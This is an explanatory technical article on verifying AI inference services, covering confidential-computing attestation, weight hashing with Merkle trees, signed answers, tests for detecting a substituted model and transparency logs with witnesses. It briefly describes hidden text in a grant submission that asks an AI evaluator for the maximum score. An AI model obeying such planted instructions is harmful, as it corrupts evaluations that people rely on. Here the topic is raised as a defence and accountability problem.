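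Services of this kind can go wrong even when nobody is cheating. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of Intel TDX and H100s on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, warns clients to compare the fields in Intel's signed result with the CPU's original report. A client that skips this check trusts the service instead of the hardware. During testing, CENSUS found a bug that showed this risk was real, and reported it to Intel.

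If the laptop checks the raw report itself, its user doesn't have to trust anyone else's verdict, but the laptop has to fetch the reference values and keep them up to date. Every option in the table depends on NVIDIA for the chip's identity, the reference values and the revocation status. For isolated networks, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores copies of the reference and revocation data on the customer's premises and requires an agreement with NVIDIA. These copies can be missing recent revocations.

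The remote service also has a privacy drawback, because NVIDIA collects the IP address of whoever makes the request and certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. If the operator's server makes the request, NVIDIA sees the server's address, not the lawyer's.

### What "driver" measurements leave out

The GPU's report covers the chip's identity, its firmware and its security settings. It does not contain a hash of the serving program or the model's weights, which software in the virtual machine sends to the GPU later as ordinary data. The firmware measurements are therefore the same whichever model the operator loads, and hashing the weights is left to software in the virtual machine.

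The report does not cover NVIDIA's driver, although some of the reference values are labelled "driver". In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer had expected the driver's reference file to contain hashes of the driver's kernel modules, the parts that run inside the operating system. The developer compiled and loaded a modified module, and the GPU's measurements still passed. A reply explained that the driver package also contains firmware for the GPU. The "driver" measurements cover this firmware once it is on the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

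This gap matters because the driver holds the session keys. A modified driver could copy them into memory that the host can read, and the host could then decrypt the lawyer's prompt on its way to the GPU. Every measurement in the GPU's report would still match. CENSUS reached the same conclusion and recommends covering the driver in the CPU's attestation. One way to do this is with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of a disk against a tree of hashes as the system reads it. If the CPU's report covers the hash at the top of the tree, a client can detect a changed driver file.

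The GPU's report can confirm that confidential mode is on, but on an H100 that mode leaves the GPU's main memory unencrypted. Some descriptions overstate what the report confirms. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), for example, describes it as confirming that hardware memory encryption is active.

### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU's

The CPU's report identifies the software in the virtual machine, including, if the operator has set it up properly, the driver. Under Intel TDX, the virtual machine first obtains a local report that only the same computer can check. A small Intel program outside the virtual machine, the quoting enclave, turns it into a signed report, called a quote, that outsiders can check. The quote contains three kinds of data that matter here:

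- a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, usually its firmware;
- four registers that accumulate hashes of software as the machine starts and runs;
- 64 bytes that software in the virtual machine can fill as it likes.

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report may come from different machines. Sending the same nonce to both does little to prevent this, because the host could pass the nonce to a GPU in another server, and that GPU would sign a genuine, recent report. NVIDIA's reports do not name the virtual machine that uses the GPU, and the TEE.fail attack exploited this by using a report from a borrowed GPU, according to the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

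The CPU and GPU reports describe one machine only if the GPU that signed its report also shares session keys with the driver. Software in the virtual machine has to establish this. It requests the report from the GPU it is connected to, checks it, and puts a hash of it in the 64 free bytes of the CPU's report. The lawyer's laptop can then use the CPU's measurements to confirm which software did the checking, and the hash to confirm which GPU report that software received. If the same 64 bytes also commit to a public encryption key, the laptop can encrypt the prompt so that only this virtual machine can read it.

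Deployed systems do this in different ways. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* describes the direct method, which puts the GPU's evidence and information about the server into the free field of the TDX quote. That field holds only 64 bytes, too few for a complete GPU report, so a hash of the report has to be used instead. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described a less direct method on Microsoft's Azure cloud. An agent in the virtual machine adds the GPU's measurements to a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many PCs. The TPM signs the measurements, and the AMD processor's report authenticates the TPM's key.

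CENSUS linked the reports through an encrypted connection, because Intel's combined method did not yet work on Google Cloud when it ran its tests.

1. The client sent a nonce to the server.
2. The server created a key pair and a certificate, and put the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the TDX quote.
3. The client checked the quote and opened an encrypted connection, accepting only that certificate.
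4. The server attested its GPU and returned NVIDIA's signed verdict over this connection.
5. The client checked the verdict and uploaded its work over the same connection.

The server chose the nonce for the GPU in step 4. The client therefore relied on the server's program to request a fresh report from the right GPU, and had to use the CPU's measurements to check that the program would do so. The other designs depend on measured software in the same way. If an operator can change the driver or the attestation program without changing the CPU's measurements, the client cannot trust the link between the two reports.

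Putting two verdicts into one signed result does not create this link either. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, 2026) proposes a common format for combined results on Azure. The draft includes an optional field that shows whether all the components are provably bound together, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". A client that needs assurance that the components are in one machine should reject the result if this field is "false", "unknown" or missing.

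The client should also check the details behind the overall verdict. The sample result in the draft gives both the CPU and the machine as a whole the favourable rating, "affirming", even though it lists the CPU's security updates as "OutOfDate" and cites two Intel security advisories. That might be acceptable to an operator for a while but not to a law firm.

The drafts are still changing. IETF's *Composite Platform Attestation* (September 2026) proposes a signed envelope for the evidence, so that a verifier receives several devices' reports already bound together.

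TDISP, the standard for giving a GPU direct access to a virtual machine's memory, would move part of the checking into the processor's trusted components. As Gu and colleagues describe it, a security manager on the CPU side checks the device's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the device. The hardware then allows direct access only to accepted devices. Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but NVIDIA's drivers still used the staging buffer at that time.

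### Several GPUs

A server with eight GPUs has eight device keys and produces eight reports. NVIDIA returns one overall verdict and separate results for each device. Intel accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, and a single failure makes the overall verdict false.

The client also needs to know how many GPUs to expect. Intel's sample rules test every GPU on the list but do not count them. If an operator left one of eight GPUs off the list, the other seven could pass while the model sent data to the eighth. A stricter rule would require eight results with eight different device identifiers, and measured software in the virtual machine would have to refuse any other GPU. The draft by Kostal and colleagues forbids adding a GPU to a running machine unless the whole machine goes through attestation again.

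In the eight-GPU mode for Hopper, data passing between GPUs crosses NVIDIA's switches unencrypted, so a client has to trust the switches as well. NVIDIA's tools can attest the switches, and the GPU results have an optional field that lists each GPU's connections to them. A verifier can use this field to look for a GPU connected to a switch that has not passed attestation.

Kostal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. A model too large for one GPU depends on such sharing, so as of July 2026 their draft did not cover the servers that run the largest models.

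## How evidence about a machine is tied to weights and to one answer

Neither the GPU's attestation report nor the CPU's identifies the model by itself. The CPU measures a confidential virtual machine at startup, before the machine reads the weights from disk. To check that the promised model will handle a settlement, a lawyer needs a report that covers a hash of the weights and the software that rejects weights that don't match it. The lawyer also needs a way to tie the request and the answer to the machine that produced the report.

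### One short hash for 140 gigabytes

Tinfoil (2026) has published its method for doing this, a tool called Modelwrap. The tool packs a model's files into a read-only disk image and hashes the image in blocks of 4,096 bytes. It then packs those hashes into blocks, hashes the new blocks, and repeats this until one hash is left, the root. This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree.

The 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model make about 34.2 million blocks. At 32 bytes per hash, the lowest level of the tree takes up 1.09 gigabytes. Each block holds 128 hashes, so the tree shrinks quickly:

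| Level | Number of hashes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One hash per block of weights | 34,179,688 | 1.09 GB |
| Second level | 267,029 | 8.5 MB |
| Third level | 2,087 | 67 KB |
| Fourth level | 17 | 544 bytes |
| Root | 1 | 32 bytes |

The whole tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the model, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurements.

A single hash of all 140 gigabytes would be as short as the root, but checking it requires reading the whole file. With a tree, the machine can check one block of weights by hashing it and the four blocks of hashes above it. The Linux feature dm-verity does this on every disk read and returns an error if the result doesn't match the root.

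Checking every read matters because the host controls the disk. If the machine checked the file once and loaded it later, the host could swap the contents in between. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for not relying on signed model files. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) avoids the problem by instead hashing the copy already in protected memory.

Tinfoil puts the root on the kernel command line, a line of settings that the operating system receives at start-up, and the processor's launch measurement covers this line. If the operator replaces the weights on the disk with those of a cheaper model but leaves the root unchanged, the reads fail and the model does not load. If the operator also changes the root to match, the machine starts normally, but its measurement changes, so the lawyer's laptop will not send the settlement.

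For a public model, anyone can download the same version, run Modelwrap and compare the roots. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to build the image for Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks on. The checks do not slow the answers, because the weights are already in GPU memory when the model starts answering.

Checks on the stored weights no longer protect them once the serving program has read them. The program could read the correct weights and reduce their precision while loading them, so the client needs the program and its settings measured too.

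If the weights are secret, outsiders have nothing to compare the root with. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the name of a proprietary model as an alias for one hash, so that users can at least detect a change. But this check would not catch an operator that sold a small model as its flagship from the first day, because the hash would always match.

### Keys that only an approved machine receives

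Users worry about getting the wrong weights, while a company that has spent millions training a model also worries that its weights will reach a machine where somebody can copy them. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how an owner can license a model to a customer without handing over a readable copy.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer's storage.
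2. The owner gives the decryption key to a key broker, a program in its own confidential virtual machine, along with a policy that identifies the approved software.
3. The customer's serving machine sends the broker an attestation report.
4. The broker compares the report with the policy and releases the key only if they match.
5. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory.

If the customer runs a different program, or the same program with different start-up options, the broker withholds the key.

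Confidential AI runs several programs, packaged as containers, on one virtual machine. The launch measurement covers the machine's base software but not the containers that start later, so two containers with different programs have the same measurement. A broker that relied on this measurement alone could give one container's key to another. The company therefore needed a separate identity for each workload. It could not get this identity from the software that schedules the containers, because the system's design treats that software as hostile.

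Key release gives the owner evidence about the machine, but it does not by itself give the lawyer evidence about the weights, because the lawyer does not see the exchange with the broker and ordinary disk encryption hides data without detecting every change to it. Tinfoil lets customers with private models encrypt the disk and still put the root hash in the report. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats the secrecy of users' data and of the weights as separate goals that one system can serve.

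### Tying a request to the machine

A correct report does not protect the lawyer unless it covers the key that the lawyer's laptop uses to encrypt the settlement. Suppose the operator keeps one machine that passes attestation and puts an ordinary server in front of it. The laptop sends a nonce to the ordinary server, which passes it to the attested machine and returns the genuine report. Every hash matches, but the laptop then encrypts the settlement with the ordinary server's key, so the operator can read it and answer with any model. The website's certificate does not prevent this, because it shows only that the server belongs to the operator.

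Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a key pair to close this gap. In the lawyer's case it would work like this:

1. The measured program creates a fresh key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key there.
2. It requests an attestation report that includes the public key.
3. The laptop checks the report and takes the public key from it.
4. The laptop uses the public key to generate a one-time key and a sealed copy of that key. It encrypts the settlement with the one-time key and sends both the ciphertext and the sealed copy.
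5. The program opens the sealed copy with its private key and decrypts the settlement.

The ordinary server can pass these messages along, but it cannot read them. If it replaces the public key with its own, the new key will not match the signed report.

Other services bind the report to the certificate of an encrypted connection, as CENSUS did in its tests. The client library from Tinfoil (2025) does this with TLS, the protocol browsers use. The connection must end inside the TEE, because a load balancer that decrypts traffic outside it would expose the text. Apple's devices encrypt each request to the keys of servers they have checked.

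In both designs, the client relies on the measured program to keep its private key secret. A program written to hand the key to the host would also produce a valid report.

### Signed answers

The lawyer's laptop now has good evidence of which machine it is connected to, but a court would have to rely on the lawyer's word for that. A recording of the encrypted connection would not help much, because both ends of a TLS connection hold the keys that protect the messages, and the lawyer could have used them to forge the operator's messages.

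A signed answer can serve as evidence for other people. Phala's *Confidential AI API* describes a service that creates a signing key inside the TEE when it starts, includes the public key in its attestation, and signs every result. Each signature covers a hash of the request together with a hash of the response, so nobody can attach a genuine answer to a different question.

How much a signed receipt proves depends on who holds the signing key. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that a receipt is only a statement by the party suspected of cheating, which is true if the operator holds the key. If the key exists only inside a measured program, the operator cannot sign a false receipt without breaking the TEE or changing the measurement. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a draft format for such receipts, therefore distinguishes checking the receipt's signature from checking the hardware evidence behind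 the key, and a verifier needs to do both.

Some designs require a new hardware report for every answer. Duddu and He found it much more efficient to have the hardware attest a signing key once and to sign the answers with that key. They also describe putting many answers into a hash tree and having the hardware sign only the root. Each user then receives the few hashes needed to connect their own answer to the root.

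How much a receipt reveals depends on the program that signs it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes running a publicly available safety filter around a developer's private AI agent. The hardware measures the filter and treats the agent as secret input, so users can confirm that the filter handled an answer but not which agent wrote it.

To convince a court later, the lawyer has to keep the exact request and response, the receipt, and the attestation report with its certificates. Text copied from the screen may not be enough, because the hash of a streamed answer also covers the formatting around each piece of the stream, as Phala's *Verify Signature* explains. The lawyer should save the receipt immediately. NanoGPT's *TEE Verification* reports that receipts from one service, RedPill, were gone within a day in its tests.

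If every check passes, the court can conclude that a machine running the measured software received this request and returned this answer. It cannot tell who sent the request, or whether the lawyer asked ten times and kept the most useful reply. It also cannot be sure of the date, because it did not choose the nonce. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses the uncertainty about the date by adding a timestamp from an outside authority.

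### Letting a model divide a budget

Suppose a city announces that Llama 3.1 405B, with a fixed system prompt, will divide €1 million between the parks department and the libraries. Each submits a written case. The finance office runs the machine, and the libraries suspect it favours the parks.

Duddu and He's design is meant for parties who do not trust one another. Their measured program produces three signed statements:

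σ_M = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

σ_in = Sign(Hash(input), nonce)

σ_inf = Sign(Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

Here π is the system prompt. The last signature ties the output to the prompt, the inputs and the weights. It has no separate place for the random seed, the number that sets the random choices a model normally makes while writing, so the departments would need to add it.

| Item | What the machine must measure or sign | What a valid report leaves unproved |
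|---|---|---|
| Code | The operating system, GPU driver, serving program and settings | That the code has no bugs, or that the city pays what the model decided |
| Weights | The root hash, which the machine enforces on every read | That the model treats both departments fairly |
| System prompt | A hash of the full text, which the city publishes in advance | That the wording is neutral |
| Inputs | A hash of each submission, signed together with the answer | That the submissions are true and contain no hidden instructions |
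| Random seed | The seed and the rule that produced it | That another seed would have given a similar split |

The seed is easy to overlook. If the finance office can run the model as often as it likes, it can publish the result it prefers. Suppose one run in ten gives the parks more than 60% of the money. The chance of at least one such result in 20 runs is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Every one of those runs would produce a valid report.

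The departments could choose the seed together. Each picks a random number and publishes its hash, and they reveal the numbers only after both hashes are public. The program combines the numbers into the seed, so neither department can steer the result. This may not stop the office from trying again, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with randomness turned off and ran the same models themselves, and the outputs never matched exactly. Those services used different hardware and software, so repeated runs on one machine would probably vary less.

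Limiting the number of runs is safer. The departments can encrypt their submissions to a fresh key that exists on only one machine. That machine's measured program accepts one run and then deletes the key. The office cannot repeat the run elsewhere because no other machine can decrypt the submissions. The program should also encrypt the answer so that only the two departments can read it. Otherwise the office could read it first and pretend the machine had crashed.

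Bicakci's design for grant applications records one hash of the original file and another of the cleaned-up text that the model receives, so an auditor can detect if someone has left out pages. The cleaning step also looks for passages that resemble instructions, such as hidden text asking for the maximum score, but Bicakci warns that it cannot catch them all. If a confidential submission is very short, such as a sum of money, its hash can reveal it, because someone could hash every plausible sum until one matched. Adding a long random number to the submission before hashing prevents this.

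The libraries should also ask who publishes the approved hashes. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency running the evaluation also maintains the list, and prefers an independent custodian. Even with an independent custodian, the finance office could have tried hundreds of prompts on its own computers before announcing the one that suited it, because Llama's weights are public. No attestation would show this. If the city publishes the prompt's text and not just its hash, the libraries can read the prompt and test it themselves.

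### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

Most users of AI services cannot get evidence of this kind. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers TEE-protected inference through its model interface, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any. Outsiders therefore have to judge from the answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

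Cai and colleagues tested how well such judgements work when an operator tries to avoid detection, mainly by serving an 8-bit copy of the advertised model. The classifiers did no better than chance. They also tried the following tests.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model what it is | 500 identity questions per model | Usually the right family, but under 5% success on size or precision |
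| Statistical comparison | 25 prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens, 100 simulated audits | Detected under 20% of full substitutions on smaller models |
| Benchmark scores | Four standard sets of questions | On one of them, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy 77.84% |

The statistical comparison measures how similar two sets of answers are. For two answers x and y, let k(x, y) be the number of positions at which they have the same token. If x and x′ come from the genuine model and y and y′ from the service, the test estimates

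MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

This value is zero if both sets come from the same distribution. To check whether a measured value is too large to be due to chance, the test shuffles the answers between the two sets 1,000 times and recalculates the value each time.

Cai and colleagues conclude that TEEs are the most robust remedy. Mixing genuine and substituted answers defeated the statistical comparison on larger models, but it does not help an operator if every request goes to a machine that the client has checked and that can load only the weights in its report. They built a prototype that ran Llama 3 8B on one H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 971 tokens per second to 943, or about 3%, and with a single request it fell by 15%. They did not report any attempt to attack the prototype. They see adoption as the main obstacle, since operators have to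 buy the hardware, open their serving code to inspection and provide hashes that users can check.

Tests on text have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how surprising each answer is to the genuine model:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

For each token, s is the surprise at seeing it, H is the surprise the model expects, and σ² is the variance. An answer from another model tends to have a high z. Honest operators also change the answers by using different settings, but this usually shifts the whole batch. The test therefore adjusts for that shift before counting the answers with z above 3.

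With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in fees, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. But in one setting it never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that setting was the previous release of the same model, at the same size, served from the developer's own platform. The auditor also needs the genuine weights to calculate the scores, so the method does not work for closed models.

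*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that does not need the weights. The tester repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, and compares the choices with those from a trusted endpoint. This can reveal a substitute because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models priced. The paper reports high detection rates across 240 pairs of models when the substitute answered every request. A reseller's customers could use this test, but it cannot check the official service if that service is the trusted endpoint. The test also rejected the right model after some changes of settings.

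These results show that text tests are more useful than Cai and colleagues found, especially against resellers. But the tests still give only statistical evidence about a batch of answers, so the lawyer cannot use them to establish which model produced the answer about the settlement.

Cryptography could in principle provide this without trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. For the most efficient full proof its authors know of, *FlashProve-Next* cites a time of 71 to 93 times that of ordinary prompt processing. Such proofs also cover an integer version of the model, whose results can differ from those of the version operators run.

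### Test results tied to a measured model

An operator could also pass a safety test with one model and serve another. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits to prevent this.

The model's owner sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends it an encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test, and its hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the program and the questions to the score. Neither side sees the other's files. The TEE publishes the signed statement in a transparency log.

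When the service starts, its own TEE downloads the audit statement and includes it in its attestation report. The TEE then hashes the weights it receives and stops if they are not the ones the auditor tested. Each answer comes with a new signed statement that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A user who finds a harmful answer can take this signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

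The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on processors without a GPU. They used Llama 3.1 8B with 4 bits per weight and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of running the model on a processor without the enclave.

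Shrinking the model may also change its score. The 4-bit copy answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and the 16-bit model on the GPU answered 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a different context size, the amount of text the model can take in. Their TEE can sign a statement that a smaller copy came from a particular original, and they suggest that an audit of the copy can stand in for one of the original. The 7.5-point gap is a reason for users of the full model to be cautious about relying on the copy's score.

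Confidential GPUs remove much of the need to shrink the model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. The model tested, GLM-5.1, has about 744 billion parameters. The auditors used a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that records a model's internal activity, which companies rarely let outsiders see.

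In ordinary use, confidential mode made GLM-5.1 take 6.7% longer. With the tool attached, the difference rose to 33.4%, mainly because the tool cannot work with CUDA graphs and the processor has to launch each step separately. An auditor can probably accept that delay, since an audit does not have to run at the speed customers need. The test showed that the method works technically, but because GLM-5.1's weights are public, it did not show that a company would trust the method with secret weights.

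## How a public software log makes hidden versions detectable

An attestation report gives the lawyer's laptop a hash of the software on the server, but the laptop also needs a way to check whether anyone else can inspect that software. If the operator published its approved hashes on its website, it could build a version of the serving program that copies every prompt to disk, include that version's hash in the list it shows the lawyer's laptop, and omit it from the list it shows everyone else. The operator could sign both lists, so the laptop would not detect the difference.

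A transparency log closes this gap if the laptop refuses any server whose software is not in the log. The operator can still run the version that copies prompts, but only after listing it where other people can find it. According to Tinfoil's *Understanding Verifiability*, for example, the company's client compares the attested measurement with one the company has recorded on Sigstore, a public log service. Apple runs its own log.

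### Eight releases in one tree

Logs use a hash tree so that the laptop can check one release without downloading the whole log. The tree is like the one Tinfoil builds over a model's weights, except that each node joins only two hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the standard construction. For example, a log might have eight entries, r₀ to r₇, each containing the measurements of one release. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two strings of bytes.

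Leaf hash: Lᵢ = H(0x00 || rᵢ)

Node hash: N = H(0x01 || left || right)

The subscripts of each node below give the first and last release it covers.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Leaves | L₀, L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄, L₅, L₆, L₇ |
| Pairs | N₀₁, N₂₃, N₄₅, N₆₇ |
| Fours | N₀₃ = H(0x01 \|\| N₀₁ \|\| N₂₃) and N₄₇ = H(0x01 \|\| N₄₅ \|\| N₆₇) |
| Root | R₈ = H(0x01 \|\| N₀₃ \|\| N₄₇) |

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from nodes. Without them, someone could join L₀ and L₁ into one string and present it as a log entry, because its hash would equal N₀₁.

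The log operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed summary is called a checkpoint. Suppose the lawyer's server runs r₅. It sends the laptop its attestation report, the checkpoint, the entry's position in the log and an inclusion proof of three hashes: L₄, N₆₇ and N₀₃.

1. It hashes the entry to get L₅ = H(0x00 || r₅).
2. It joins this with L₄ to get N₄₅ = H(0x01 || L₄ || L₅).
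3. It joins this with N₆₇ to get N₄₇ = H(0x01 || N₄₅ || N₆₇).
4. It joins this with N₀₃ to get R₈ = H(0x01 || N₀₃ || N₄₇).
5. It compares the result with the root in the checkpoint and checks the log's signature.

To make an unlisted release appear listed, the operator would have to find other hashes that produce the same root, which is as hard as finding two inputs with the same hash. The proof is 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The laptop can check all this without contacting the log, so the log receives no information about who is using which release.

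A consistency proof uses the same tree to show that nobody has rewritten the log's history. Suppose a researcher saved the root when the log had six entries:

R₆ = H(0x01 || N₀₃ || N₄₅)

The log now has eight entries. Its operator supplies N₀₃, N₄₅ and N₆₇. The researcher first computes R₆ from N₀₃ and N₄₅ and compares it with the saved root, then adds N₆₇ to compute R₈ and compares that with the new checkpoint. If both match, the first six entries have not changed, because both roots depend on the same N₀₃ and N₄₅. If the operator had replaced r₂, N₀₃ would be different and no set of hashes would produce both roots. The proof is shorter between some sizes. For example, a researcher who had saved the root at four entries would need only N₄₇, because the saved root is N₀₃. For a million entries, the proof has at most 21 hashes.

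### Four checks that are easy to confuse

People who say they have verified a log may have done only part of the work. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes four checks.

| Check | What it establishes | Who performs it | What can go undetected without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The server's release is in the log | The client, before sending the prompt | The server runs a release that no outsider can find |
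| Consistency | The log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint | Witnesses, monitors, or anyone who saved a checkpoint | The operator removes a release after using it |
| Shared view | Everyone sees the same log | Witnesses, whose signatures clients and monitors check | The operator shows the lawyer a separate log |
| Inspection | The releases do what the operator promised | Monitors and people who can judge the contents | A harmful release sits in public view |

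A monitor is a program that follows the log and examines new entries. It has to download all of them, even if its owner cares about only one product, because an operator who offered a search function could leave entries out of the results, and the proofs would not reveal the omission. An operator could also keep showing monitors an old checkpoint so that they never see the newest release. Valsorda later found this gap in the original code for *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, which adds a log to a directory of encryption keys step by step. Monitors can close the gap by checking the time on the witnesses' signatures.

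Who can check a log entry depends on what it contains. The Go programming language's log records a hash for each version of each package, and anyone can check that no version appears with two different hashes. In Sigstore's log, only the owner of an identity can tell whether a signature made in that name is genuine. An AI service needs both kinds of check. The operator's staff can spot a release that someone logged with a stolen key, and outsiders can look for code that copies prompts.

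Inspection is also much slower than the other checks. The laptop sends the settlement within seconds of checking inclusion, while a researcher might need weeks to find the offending code. The log prevents the operator from denying that it approved the release, but it can't undo the disclosure. Valsorda describes this as the operator staking its reputation to give others time to check.

### Split views and witnesses

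Inclusion and consistency proofs do not stop an operator from showing different users different logs, which is called a split view. Two logs could have the same first seven releases, but the eighth could be the prompt-copying version in the lawyer's log and a harmless one in everyone else's. Each log has its own root, so the operator can produce valid proofs for both. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent split views and that users therefore have to treat each certificate log as a trusted third party.

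Anyone who held both checkpoints could prove the fraud, because the operator has signed two different roots for a log of eight entries. But the lawyer sees only one of them and the monitors see only the other. A witness brings them together. It is an independent server that remembers the latest checkpoint it has signed for each log, and it works like this:

1. The operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the one it last signed.
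2. The witness checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one.
4. The client accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Once a witness has signed the lawyer's version of the log, it will not sign the public version, because no valid proof connects the two. Witnesses need few resources because they store one checkpoint per log and never read the entries. In Valsorda's system, they delay a new checkpoint by less than a second. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, has clients check for signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

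The size of the quorum matters. Suppose there are n witnesses, clients require signatures from k of them, and monitors require m. Any two such groups have at least

k + m − n

witnesses in common. With ten witnesses and clients that require three, an operator could send the lawyer's log to three witnesses and the public log to the other seven. All ten would behave honestly and the split view would still succeed. Valsorda therefore recommends showing monitors signatures from at least eight, since 3 + 8 − 10 = 1. That one shared witness has to be honest, so protection against f dishonest witnesses requires k + m − n to be greater than f.

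Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Geomys, which runs the directory, also runs one of the witnesses. A dishonest Geomys could sign two conflicting versions of the log and get each of the other two witnesses to sign a different one, so neither would see the conflict. Monitors could prevent this by insisting on all three signatures. The weakness hardly matters in a demonstration, but an AI company's own witness should not count towards the quorum that protects its customers.

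### What happened with web certificates

Logs of this kind were first widely used for the certificates that identify websites. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a browser accepts one from any authority on its list. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this break-in motivated Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets site owners look for certificates they did not request. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed timestamps from at least two logs.

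A signed timestamp is only a promise to add the certificate soon. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to designing logs, explains that such promises let a log process entries in batches and keep running while its storage is down, but someone then has to check that the log kept them. An AI service releases software far less often than certificate authorities issue certificates, so it can wait for an inclusion proof before deploying a release.

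The system has logged many certificates that nobody then checked. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up website names, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. All twelve were in public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs itself and offers customers a monitor that warns them about unexpected certificates, yet it learned of these only in September 2025, from outsiders. Its monitor did not send alerts for numerical addresses. It also produced more alerts than staff could review, so the company had turned them off for some of its domains.

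Cloudflare says the discovery was also lucky because most programs that use its lookup service do not require certificates to be in a log, so Fina's certificates could have worked in some of them without ever becoming public. An AI service's log likewise protects only users whose client refuses unlisted software.

### Logs for any software

Rekor, the log of the Sigstore project, records software signatures from many developers. The security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) that an entry identifies the code repository and the automated process that made the signature. A company that records its releases in Rekor does not run the log, so it would need the log operator's help to show different users different versions of the log. Trail of Bits has been improving a monitor that warns developers when someone signs in their name.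 Sigstore has also built a second version of Rekor and had planned to make it the default, but its *Rekor evolution* reports that the first version will stay the default for now, partly because the move to signatures that resist quantum computers will require users to make changes anyway.

The IETF's version is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that checks a signed statement against its admission rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. The service must also log the rules so that auditors can repeat the checks. The architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists a companion document on programming interfaces as still being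 edited.

SCITT could be useful for AI services because several parties can register statements about the same release, even contradictory ones. A security firm could register its finding that release r₅ does not store prompts, and the lawyer's laptop could require that statement as well as the operator's. But a receipt proves only who made a statement. The firm could be careless or wrong, and an auditor with an unwelcome finding could decide not to register it.

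### From readable source to a logged binary

A log usually holds hashes of releases, because the files can be very large. Inspectors cannot recover a file from its hash, so the operator also has to publish the files. Writing about encryption keys, Valsorda points out that if the operator loses the original behind a logged hash, outsiders cannot tell this from a refusal to show them something malicious. A monitor that finds a hash without a file should therefore raise an alarm.

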